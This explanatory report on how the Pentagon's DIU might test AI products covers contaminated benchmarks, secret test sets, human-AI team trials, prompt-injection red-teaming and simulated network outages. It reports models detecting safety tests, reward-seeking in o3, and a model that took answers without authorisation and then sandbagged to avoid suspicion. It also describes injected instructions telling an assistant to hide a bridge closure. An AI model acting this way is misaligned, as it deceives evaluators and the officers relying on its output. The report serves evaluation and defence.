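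Scoring can also be too strict. OpenAI had recommended the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When it later examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks, an automated check judged 27.4 per cent of them broken and human annotators judged 34.1 per cent broken, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). One common fault is a test that demands an exact word or format that the instructions never mention. A model that has memorised the test can therefore pass a task that a capable model fails.

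OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of leading models on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may have had tests that were too lenient, but memory of the training data is another likely reason. OpenAI's earlier *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that models trained on that benchmark's problems were more likely to succeed because they had learned what the vague tests required.

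Qin and colleagues found more direct signs of such memory in Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 9 of 63 command-line tasks, it mentioned rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions, while its predecessor did so on one. In a music task, it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but this is weak evidence because vocal ranges are textbook knowledge. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which Qin and colleagues repeated in part, is more convincing. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

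Finding faults in a benchmark takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an AI agent compared the instructions of all 731 tasks with their tests, and then four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, making at least 2,924 attempts in total. The audit flagged 200 tasks, and the researchers dropped 89 from the final version. AI auditors also need supervision, because they can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a comparison of auditors' findings with faults that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. In that comparison, counting every flagged task as a correct detection overstated the auditors' success by up to 54 percentage points.

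Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every ranking should come with an audit trail containing the audit results, the hidden requirements, the checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of tasks. DIU could reasonably require the same record from the company that builds its benchmarks, even if only cleared staff could read it.

### Models that recognise a test

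A language model can often tell a test from real work. Invented place names, an unusually tidy folder or a message about scoring may reveal the test. Neo Research, a testing company in Singapore, put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation and measured how often they recognised the test and adjusted their answers. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a score of 60 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and 39 per cent for GLM 5.1. A model has much less reason to behave differently when it calculates fuel for a convoy than it does in these dramatic scenarios.

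A related danger comes from reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards rather than what its developers intended. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because the grader nearly always rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.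 The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = (broken promises when the grader rewards completion) − (broken promises when the grader rewards honesty)

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 points in an earlier version (40 and 24 per cent) to 78 points in a late one (87 and 9 per cent). The researchers also gave the models beliefs about harmless matters of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

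The run had no safety training, so these versions of o3 differed from the product OpenAI sold. Most of the tasks involved coding, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They did not study whether a model would treat a Pentagon harness as its grader, and their results don't show that any product on GenAI.mil behaves this way.

For many government benchmarks, a model that aims for a good grade is harmless. If the test is to find contradictions in flood reports, such a model will try hard to find them, which is what the tester wants to measure. The model becomes a problem when the scoring guide differs from the real need. The guide for the flood benchmark allows up to two false alarms per packet before deducting marks, so a model that had learned this could add two speculative warnings to every summary without lowering its score.

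Tests of conduct are more vulnerable. An agent might report its own mistakes during an evaluation because it expects a grader to reward honesty, then hide them in an office where it expects no grader. Højmark and colleagues collected examples of similar behaviour in other models. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A harness that flagged only implausibly high scores would have missed this.

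Testers can run the same tasks with and without signs of grading and compare the results. This doubles the number of runs, and a model that recognises both versions as tests will behave the same in each. Testers can also build tasks from real records and check samples of the product's everyday work, but both require staff with the right clearances, who are scarce. Reading a model's internal activity may eventually help. Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A government tester would need the vendor's help to read a closed model's internal activity.

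### Secret test sets at NIST

NIST launched a programme of secret tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations can volunteer as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits an original dataset that others cannot get, along with a task to perform on it. NIST runs the models on the data in its own closed testing environment and tells the data provider how well the leading models did (NIST, 2026). Model providers submit their models and learn how those models compare with others, but do not receive the test data.

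NIST accepts any model that fits its programming interface and meets the evaluation rules, and tests models in the order they arrive. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material below the level of secret. NIST keeps the test items private but publishes the names of each model, the organisation that submitted it and the dataset, along with the task, the score and a measure of uncertainty.

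NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three image tests. Models read measurements from quantum devices (641 trials), check reported variants in the human genome (10,000 trials) and spot public safety events in video frames (3,000 trials). The first scores in NIST's *AITE Test Results* come from a single unnamed example model. Its average error rate on the genome test was 0.56, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.55 to 0.57. Random guessing would give about 0.50, so the model was no use for this task. Unlike with a public benchmark, NIST can be fairly confident that a later, better score will not come from memorised questions.

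AITE is still very small. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests and warns that current results may not carry over to new data or tasks. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a company from using each published score to learn whether its latest change helped, and the road map sets no limit on the number of versions a company may submit.

An agency with an unclassified task could in principle join AITE as a data provider now. For secret and top secret work, the government would need a similar arrangement on its own networks.

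### The drawbacks of classified tests

Classified questions never appear on the public web, which is where benchmark questions most commonly get into training data. But outsiders, who find many of the faults in public benchmarks, can't check them. A corrected edition of SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, draws on 119 problem tasks that people had reported publicly. A top secret benchmark might have only a dozen readers with the clearance, the expertise and the time. If it had faults at the same rate as SWE-Bench Pro, about 60 of its 200 questions would be broken, and a vendor that lost a contract because of them would have no way to find out.

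Officials may keep the method secret as well as the questions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* covers a separate, voluntary testing framework. The administration declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

Running the test can also leak secret questions, because the harness has to send each one to the model. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every question. The government keeps the answer key, but the vendor's experts could write another. A contract can forbid the vendor to store the questions or train on them, though officials would find it hard to verify compliance.

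The government avoids this exposure if it runs the model on machines it controls. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* has participants package their software in containers, which bundle a program with what it needs to run, and allows network access only under certain conditions. Vendors of closed models may be reluctant to hand over a copy, since the model is their most valuable property. Classified questions can't go to an ordinary commercial server, so the risk of exposure is probably greatest for MYSTIC DEPOT's unclassified benchmarks.

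DIU could split each unclassified benchmark into two sets. It would use one to test vendor-hosted models and treat that set as public after the first use. The other would be held in reserve and never leave government machines. For classified benchmarks, DIU could pay a few cleared outside experts to look for faults, and publish a similar unclassified test made by the same method. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the method, such as a scoring rule that rewards speculative warnings, but the cleared experts would still have to catch any wrong answers in the classified answer key.

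## Measuring people and AI working together

DIU wants to know how well officers and analysts work with an AI product, in addition to how the product scores on its own. A harness can produce that score without involving users, but studying how people work with the product requires an experiment with human participants. According to DefenseScoop, officials want interfaces that let experts assess "human workload, usability, and mission performance" for people alone, AI alone and the two together.

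### An experiment with three groups

To test the flood headquarters' assistant, researchers could recruit 60 duty officers and randomly assign half to write the evening summary alone and half to write it with the assistant. The assistant would also process every packet by itself, as a third group. Without random assignment, officers who already like AI would probably volunteer for the assisted group, and they may differ from the rest in age, skill or patience.

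All three groups need the same packets and the same scoring guide. The officers working alone should keep the maps, search tools and phone lists they normally use, since taking these away would make the assistant look better than it is. The assistant needs good instructions when it works alone, because poor ones would lower its score and exaggerate the team's advantage over it. The graders should not know which group wrote each summary.

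The main measure is the summary's score on the scoring guide, and the second is the time from opening a packet to handing in the summary. Summary quality is only a stand-in for a mission outcome, so to get closer to one, the researchers could give the summaries to convoy planners and count how many of the resulting routes cross a closed bridge.

### Workload and usability

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, a person rates six kinds of load from 0 to 100. The ratings below are invented.

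| Scale | What the officer rates | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and searching the task took | 80 | 60 |
| Physical demand | How much bodily effort it took | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the work felt | 75 | 45 |
| Performance | How well it went (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 35 |
| Effort | How hard the officer had to work | 70 | 50 |
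| Frustration | How irritated or stressed the officer felt | 55 | 70 |
| Average | | 55 | 45 |

The average falls by 10 points even though frustration rises by 15, perhaps because the assistant raises too many false alarms. A report should therefore include all six ratings. In the original version, the officer also picks the scale that mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. Each scale's weight in the average is the number of times the officer picked it. Many researchers skip this weighting step.

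A low rating can mean that the assistant took over the tedious part of the job, or that the officer stopped checking its work. A log of which reports the officer opened would help to tell these apart.

Researchers often measure usability with the System Usability Scale, ten statements about a product that people rate from 1 to 5. A formula converts the ratings to a score from 0 to 100.

The military has some experience with such measures. During DASH 2, a trial of AI tools for managing air battles, the U.S. Air Force collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. When a team does badly, testers can use a framework from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) to look for the cause in the person's training, abilities and fatigue as well as in the machine's hardware and decision-making.

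### Helping a person and beating the better of the two

Imagine that the officers average 70 points alone, the assistant 80 and the officers with the assistant 77. Two comparisons are possible:

gain over people alone = 77 − 70 = +7

gain over the better of the two = 77 − max(70, 80) = −3

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls a positive result on the first comparison human augmentation and a positive result on the second human-AI synergy. In the notice that Peck quotes, DIU's standard is synergy. The assistant clearly helps the officers, but the team does not meet that standard.

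Some researchers consider this the wrong standard. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it, partly because regulators require human oversight. The same argument applies at the headquarters if an officer has to sign every summary. Even then, the AI-only group is worth including, because it shows that the assistant outscored the officers by 10 points while the team gained only 7, so a better way of working could add more.

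Chance also makes the second comparison slightly unfair to the team. If officers and assistant would both average 75 in the long run, and each measured average has a standard error of 3 points, the higher of the two will typically be near 77. A team that truly scores 75 would then seem to fall short. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the team separately with people and with AI, and requiring it to beat both.

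### Results from medicine, office work and military planning

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 7.5 points. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

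The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the team beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the team trailed it by 0.54. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that the review describes, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI.

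*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits over people alone, so the 0.53 may be too high. But almost none of the studies were in the 2024 review, which makes the similar pattern more convincing.

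Many of the most useful recent trials come from medicine, where researchers can compare a diagnosis with a known answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and let half the doctors use a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on that trial with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on both. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, some of whom received suggestions from GPT-5. The figures for Goh and colleagues come from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

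| Trial | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above people alone |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

None of the three teams scored higher than the AI alone. The gap was not statistically significant in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but they based the AI's score on only 30 answers.

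The kidney trial also shows why people working alone should form a separate group. Clinicians in the AI group first answered without AI, and 25.4 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 37.2 per cent in the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they expected help, or the group may have been weaker by chance. The benefit of AI is 32 percentage points when measured within the AI group, but 20 when measured between the groups. Everett and colleagues had no separate group and took their figure for people alone, 75 per cent, from first answers like these, so it may be too low.

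A trial at the Central Bank of Ireland tested work closer to the desk work of a headquarters. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that staff using generative AI finished a document task 34 per cent faster, with answers of 17 per cent higher quality, but that the evidence was mixed when a data analysis task was included. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. AI improved the quality of medical notes, but between 26 and 36 per cent still had factual errors.

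The Air Force's results look more dramatic. In its DASH 3 experiment in late 2025, six companies' tools and military staff from three countries planned responses to problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people, who took about 19 minutes.

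The comparison favoured the AI in several ways. Most participants had no training in the kind of problems they were given, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material for it. The 97 per cent is the best of six results rather than a typical one. More importantly for DIU's question, the account gives no score for people and AI planning together. The Air Force's evaluators would need that score to learn whether an officer who edits the tool's plans improves them.

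If the pattern in the two reviews holds, DIU's standard will become harder to meet as models improve, because more tasks will be like the hotel reviews, where the AI is better than the person and the person's corrections do more harm than good. An office's staff could then gain more from AI every year while staff and AI together fall further behind the AI alone.

### Too much trust and too little

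A person can spoil good advice by ignoring it or bad advice by following it. Researchers call these under-reliance and over-reliance, and a team's average score doesn't reveal which of them is to blame. The usual way to separate them is to have each person answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer:

under-reliance = wrong first answers kept ÷ wrong first answers followed by correct advice

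over-reliance = right first answers dropped ÷ right first answers followed by wrong advice

In the kidney trial, the clinicians gave 178 wrong first answers that were followed by a correct suggestion. They corrected 85 of these answers and kept 93, so under-reliance was 52 per cent. This explains much of the gap between the team and GPT-5.

On over-reliance, Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from the AI. But the 69 seem to include cases in which the AI was also right and could not have misled anyone, so there may have been very few real opportunities for over-reliance. Accuracy in the AI group rose from 25.4 to 57.5 per cent through 85 corrections and one new error, which implies about 260 answers in the group, of which about 67 were right at first, close to the reported 69.

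Good models make few mistakes, so testers often plant some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT advice on six cases, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

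Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of inexperienced ones from 80 to 20 per cent. The radiologists saw the suggestion while deciding, whereas the kidney specialists had already committed to an answer, which may be one reason the specialists so rarely changed a right answer.

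Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. An officer who reroutes a convoy because of a false warning makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a closed bridge because the assistant did not flag it makes an error of omission. A test of the flood assistant should therefore include both false and missing flags. It should not include too many of these errors, because officers who find one in every other packet will start to check everything, which they may not do on an ordinary evening.

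The person can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do this. If an AI echoes the officer's view, the officer loses the benefit of a second opinion, and testing the AI alone would not reveal the problem.

Dividing the work is one way to reduce both problems. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model was more accurate than most of them. Its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its advice too little weight. The lead researcher, Pranav Rajpurkar, proposed letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments that split the work, although other differences between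 the experiments could explain this. DIU could add a fourth group that divides the work this way, since a team that fails with one way of working may succeed with another.

### Why this part is the hardest to automate

Software can assign officers to groups, time them, present the questionnaires and log every click. It can't supply the officers. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the number needed in each group to detect the 7-point gain four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, is

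n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 7² = 72

That makes 144 officers for one product. Detecting the 3-point shortfall against the assistant would take about 196 officers in the assisted group alone, even if the harness had already measured the assistant's own score precisely. Each officer can complete only a few cases. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues averaged fewer than four in an hour, for which they received $100 or $199. A secret office with a dozen analysts has too few people to run an experiment of this size.

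People also learn between trials, unlike a fixed model. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors judged 40 cases without AI and then the same cases with AI later that day, so some of any improvement could come from seeing the cases a second time. Using new packets for the second round avoids this but requires two sets of equal difficulty. Researchers can also have half the officers start with the assistant and half without, so that practice benefits both conditions equally.

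Other kinds of learning are desirable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical experiment had one session, about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In studies where the AI explained its advice, teams beat the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30 if people got feedback and trailed by 0.31 if they did not. The first figure is uncertain, and no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Still, a one-hour test of new users probably underestimates what officers could do after three months with the assistant.

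But a study that gives officers three months to learn will report on an old model. Everett and colleagues needed almost six weeks to enrol their 70 doctors, longer than the 30 days Hegseth allows for deploying a new model. The kidney trial of GPT-5 came out in June 2026, and by October Vaccaro and colleagues were using GPT-6 models to read the literature. Researchers may not find a faster method soon. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, notes that there has been little progress on methods for evaluating human-machine teams.

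### Smaller panels and simulated officers

A standing panel would be the most practical substitute for a full trial. Twenty officers could spend one afternoon a month on a fresh set of packets, doing half with the current assistant and half without. Comparing each officer's two scores removes much of the variation between people. If the difference had a standard deviation of 10 points across officers, the panel would detect a gain of about 6 points four times out of five. It could confirm the 7-point benefit in the example but would usually miss the 3-point shortfall. After a year, its members would be far more practised than an ordinary duty officer, so the headquarters would have to replace some of them regularly and report newcomers' scores separately.

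Language models can reduce the cost of the material. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used AI-written patient cases, which experts reviewed, to study how doctors respond to AI advice on breast imaging. The method makes larger studies affordable, but the doctors read descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves. AI-written field reports might likewise be easier to read than real ones, and they would not ease the shortage of officers.

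Another option is to run a full trial only when the harness finds a large change in the AI's own score. This could miss changes in team results, because equally accurate AI can lead to very different team results, as it did with the hotel reviews and the birds. Team results can also change when the product presents its advice differently, even if the model stays the same. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice had a large effect on accuracy. Two formats, a standard answer and a list of possible diagnoses, brought no significant improvement over working without AI.

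A second language model could also play the duty officer, reading the assistant's flags and deciding which to accept. The harness could then test hundreds of simulated teams overnight, which would help find obvious faults, such as warnings that a reader can't trace to a report. But a model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and its answers to the NASA-TLX would be invented. There is also no reason to assume that it would follow bad advice as often as an officer does. To check, researchers would have to give the same planted errors to real officers and compare the results, then repeat the comparison whenever they changed the simulated officer's model.

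## Testing under attack, on failing networks and in classified systems

DIU also wants the harness to test AI products while somebody attacks them and while their network connection fails. The harness itself has to work on systems with no connection to the internet. Civilian testers sometimes face one of these conditions, but rarely all of them.

### How automated red-teaming works

A common way to attack an agent is to hide instructions in material it will read, such as an email or a web page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that it works because agents based on language models generally receive their developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input, with no clear separation between them.

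Someone trying to disrupt the flood relief effort could send the headquarters a field report that also tells the AI assistant to leave the closure of Mill Bridge out of its summary. To test for this, a harness stores a library of attacks and inserts them into the packets one at a time. Each packet then contains a legitimate task, writing the summary, and a malicious one, hiding the closure. The harness checks the assistant's actions and its summary, and counts the attack as a success if the assistant carried out the malicious task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

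The harness should also run the same packets without the attacks, because the assistant might overlook the closure anyway. If it omits the closure on 12 of 40 packets with attacks and on 4 of the same 40 without them, the attacks probably caused about 8 of the omissions, so their success rate is nearer 20 per cent than 30. Clean runs also help testers spot a product that resists attacks only because it refuses to do much work.

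### What an attack success rate measures

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. This condition makes sense for a headquarters, where the duty officer reads the summary and rarely the log.

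Every model failed at least once, but the figures for any one model depend on what the researchers counted:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Success rate of attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.5 per cent even though attackers beat the same model in 13 of 37 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an even greater contrast in a competition with 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. About 3 per cent of the attacks succeeded, but a benchmark that the organisers built from the results had an attack success rate near 100 per cent.

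These rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often real attacks will work. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. But each attack had to succeed in a single turn rather than build up in stages. Some of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, though participants saw only anonymised model names.

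An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 = 0.39

Real attempts aren't fully independent, so this formula can exaggerate the danger. When CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost always succeed, so some of the attacks must have kept failing.

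CAISI also recommends reporting each malicious task separately, because some do far more damage than others. One of its five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. If attacks on the flood assistant succeed 5 per cent of the time on average, the headquarters needs to know whether those attacks changed the layout of the summary or sent the convoy plan to an outsider.

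### Why a low rate against known attacks proves little

CAISI and AISI ran a simple test of this in work that CAISI published in January 2025. The best existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. Their red-teamers then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated workplaces that the red-teamers had not used to develop them.

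That model is now very old, but later work found the same weakness in defences designed to stop attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that an automated attacker revised after seeing the results. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with revised ones.

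A stored library of attacks is still worth running on every new model, because it takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned. Its value depends on which models the attacks were developed against. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. If a contractor built its library by attacking weak open models, nearly every good product would get a reassuring score.

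The harness can imitate an attacker who adapts by using a second AI model to write attacks, study the responses and try again. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets against such an attacker, in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a filter in ordinary software, which checked each reply before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging for preventing leaks, because software can recognise a password in a reply, but it would be much harder to write a filter that detects an omission, such as a missing bridge.

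An automated attacker may also fail because it is a poor attacker. *RAISED* (2026) tried a published attack tool on several models and defences, and in most cases the tool never had a success to learn from. The paper warns that such a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". DIU could require the harness to attack a known weak model first, and to discard the attacker's results if it can't beat that model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for each defence, the generated attacks sometimes did worse than a simple fixed one. A harness should therefore run both kinds and report the higher success rate, along with how many attempts the attacker had. That rate is a minimum, because an attacker with more time may do better.

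Skilled people remain useful for the same reason. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions as a way to find what dedicated adversaries can do, particularly against models that already resist known attacks. The government can't hold a public competition on a secret product, but it could hold one on an unclassified version and then test the secret product with the successful attacks. It would have to guard those attacks carefully, because an enemy could use any that work on a product in service. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on a closed model, and shared the full collection with CAISI and AISI.

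Adversarial prompts are only one way an enemy might attack "any AI system". DARPA (2025) states in slides for its SABER programme that "assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems does not exist", and lists corrupted sensor data and electronic warfare among the threats. Software that recognises vehicles in photographs takes no prompts, so testers would need altered images or physical objects that confuse it. Press accounts of MYSTIC DEPOT mention "attack patterns" as well as prompts, a phrase that allows such tests but does not clearly require them.

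### Simulating a failing network

Soldiers can lose their connection when an enemy jams radio signals or attacks satellites. They may also stop transmitting to avoid revealing their position. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* cites Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka as an example of how quickly an army can find and destroy a command post that reveals its location. The military calls these conditions denied, degraded, intermittent or limited (DDIL), and the Atlantic Council advises US forces to assume that their systems will have to work in them.

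According to DefenseScoop, DIU wants to simulate these conditions "in a controlled, reproducible environment". The usual method is to place a small program between the AI product and the network. The program follows a script that delays some messages, discards others and sometimes cuts the connection. If it uses the same script and random sequence each time, every product is tested with the same outages at the same moments, so testers can compare the results fairly.

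*AgentComm-Bench* (2026) does this for groups of cooperating machines, such as vehicles. It can delay messages by up to 500 milliseconds, discard up to 80 per cent of them, or leave the machines working from old information. By default it applies each problem separately, which makes it easier to see what caused a failure. Jamming tends to cause several problems at once, so a military harness also needs scripts that combine them. One scenario in *EdgeAgentX-DT* (2025) starts a jammer 50 seconds into the simulation. Over the next 30 seconds, about 80 per cent of data packets within a kilometre are lost and the delay on surviving connections exceeds five seconds.

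#### A remote model or a local one

Suppose that a supply unit can use a large remote model that answers 85 per cent of its questions correctly. The link is up only 60 per cent of the time, and a question that can't get through counts as a failure. The share of questions the model answers correctly is then

0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51

A smaller model on the unit's own computer answers 70 per cent correctly and doesn't need the link. The remote model does better only if the link is up more than 82 per cent of the time (0.70 ÷ 0.85). The remote model would score 15 points higher than the smaller one on an ordinary benchmark, but it scores 19 points lower on this network.

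The unit could also use the remote model whenever the link is up and the local one when it isn't:

| Link is up | Remote only | Local only | Remote with local backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 68% | 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| 20% | 17% | 70% | 73% |

The combination is at least as good as either model alone in every row, as long as the software quickly detects that the link is down. If it waits two minutes before switching, the backup model's answer may come too late. A harness should therefore test the switching as well as the two models, and report a score for each level of connection instead of one average.

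The pattern of the outages matters as much as their total length. If 40 per cent of requests fail at random, a product that tries three times will get through 1 − 0.4³ = 94 per cent of the time, which raises the remote model's score to about 80 per cent. If the link instead goes down for 24 minutes in every hour, three quick tries during an outage will all fail. The remote model therefore scores higher than the local one on the first network and lower on the second, although both networks are up 60 per cent of the time.

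Agents are more vulnerable to network failures because they need many exchanges to finish one job. An agent that exchanges ten messages with a remote model, each with a 95 per cent chance of getting through, will complete only 60 per cent of its jobs unless it can resend a message or resume where it stopped. The simple calculation may also overstate the remote model's performance, because an enemy is most likely to jam the network during an attack, when the questions are probably hardest.

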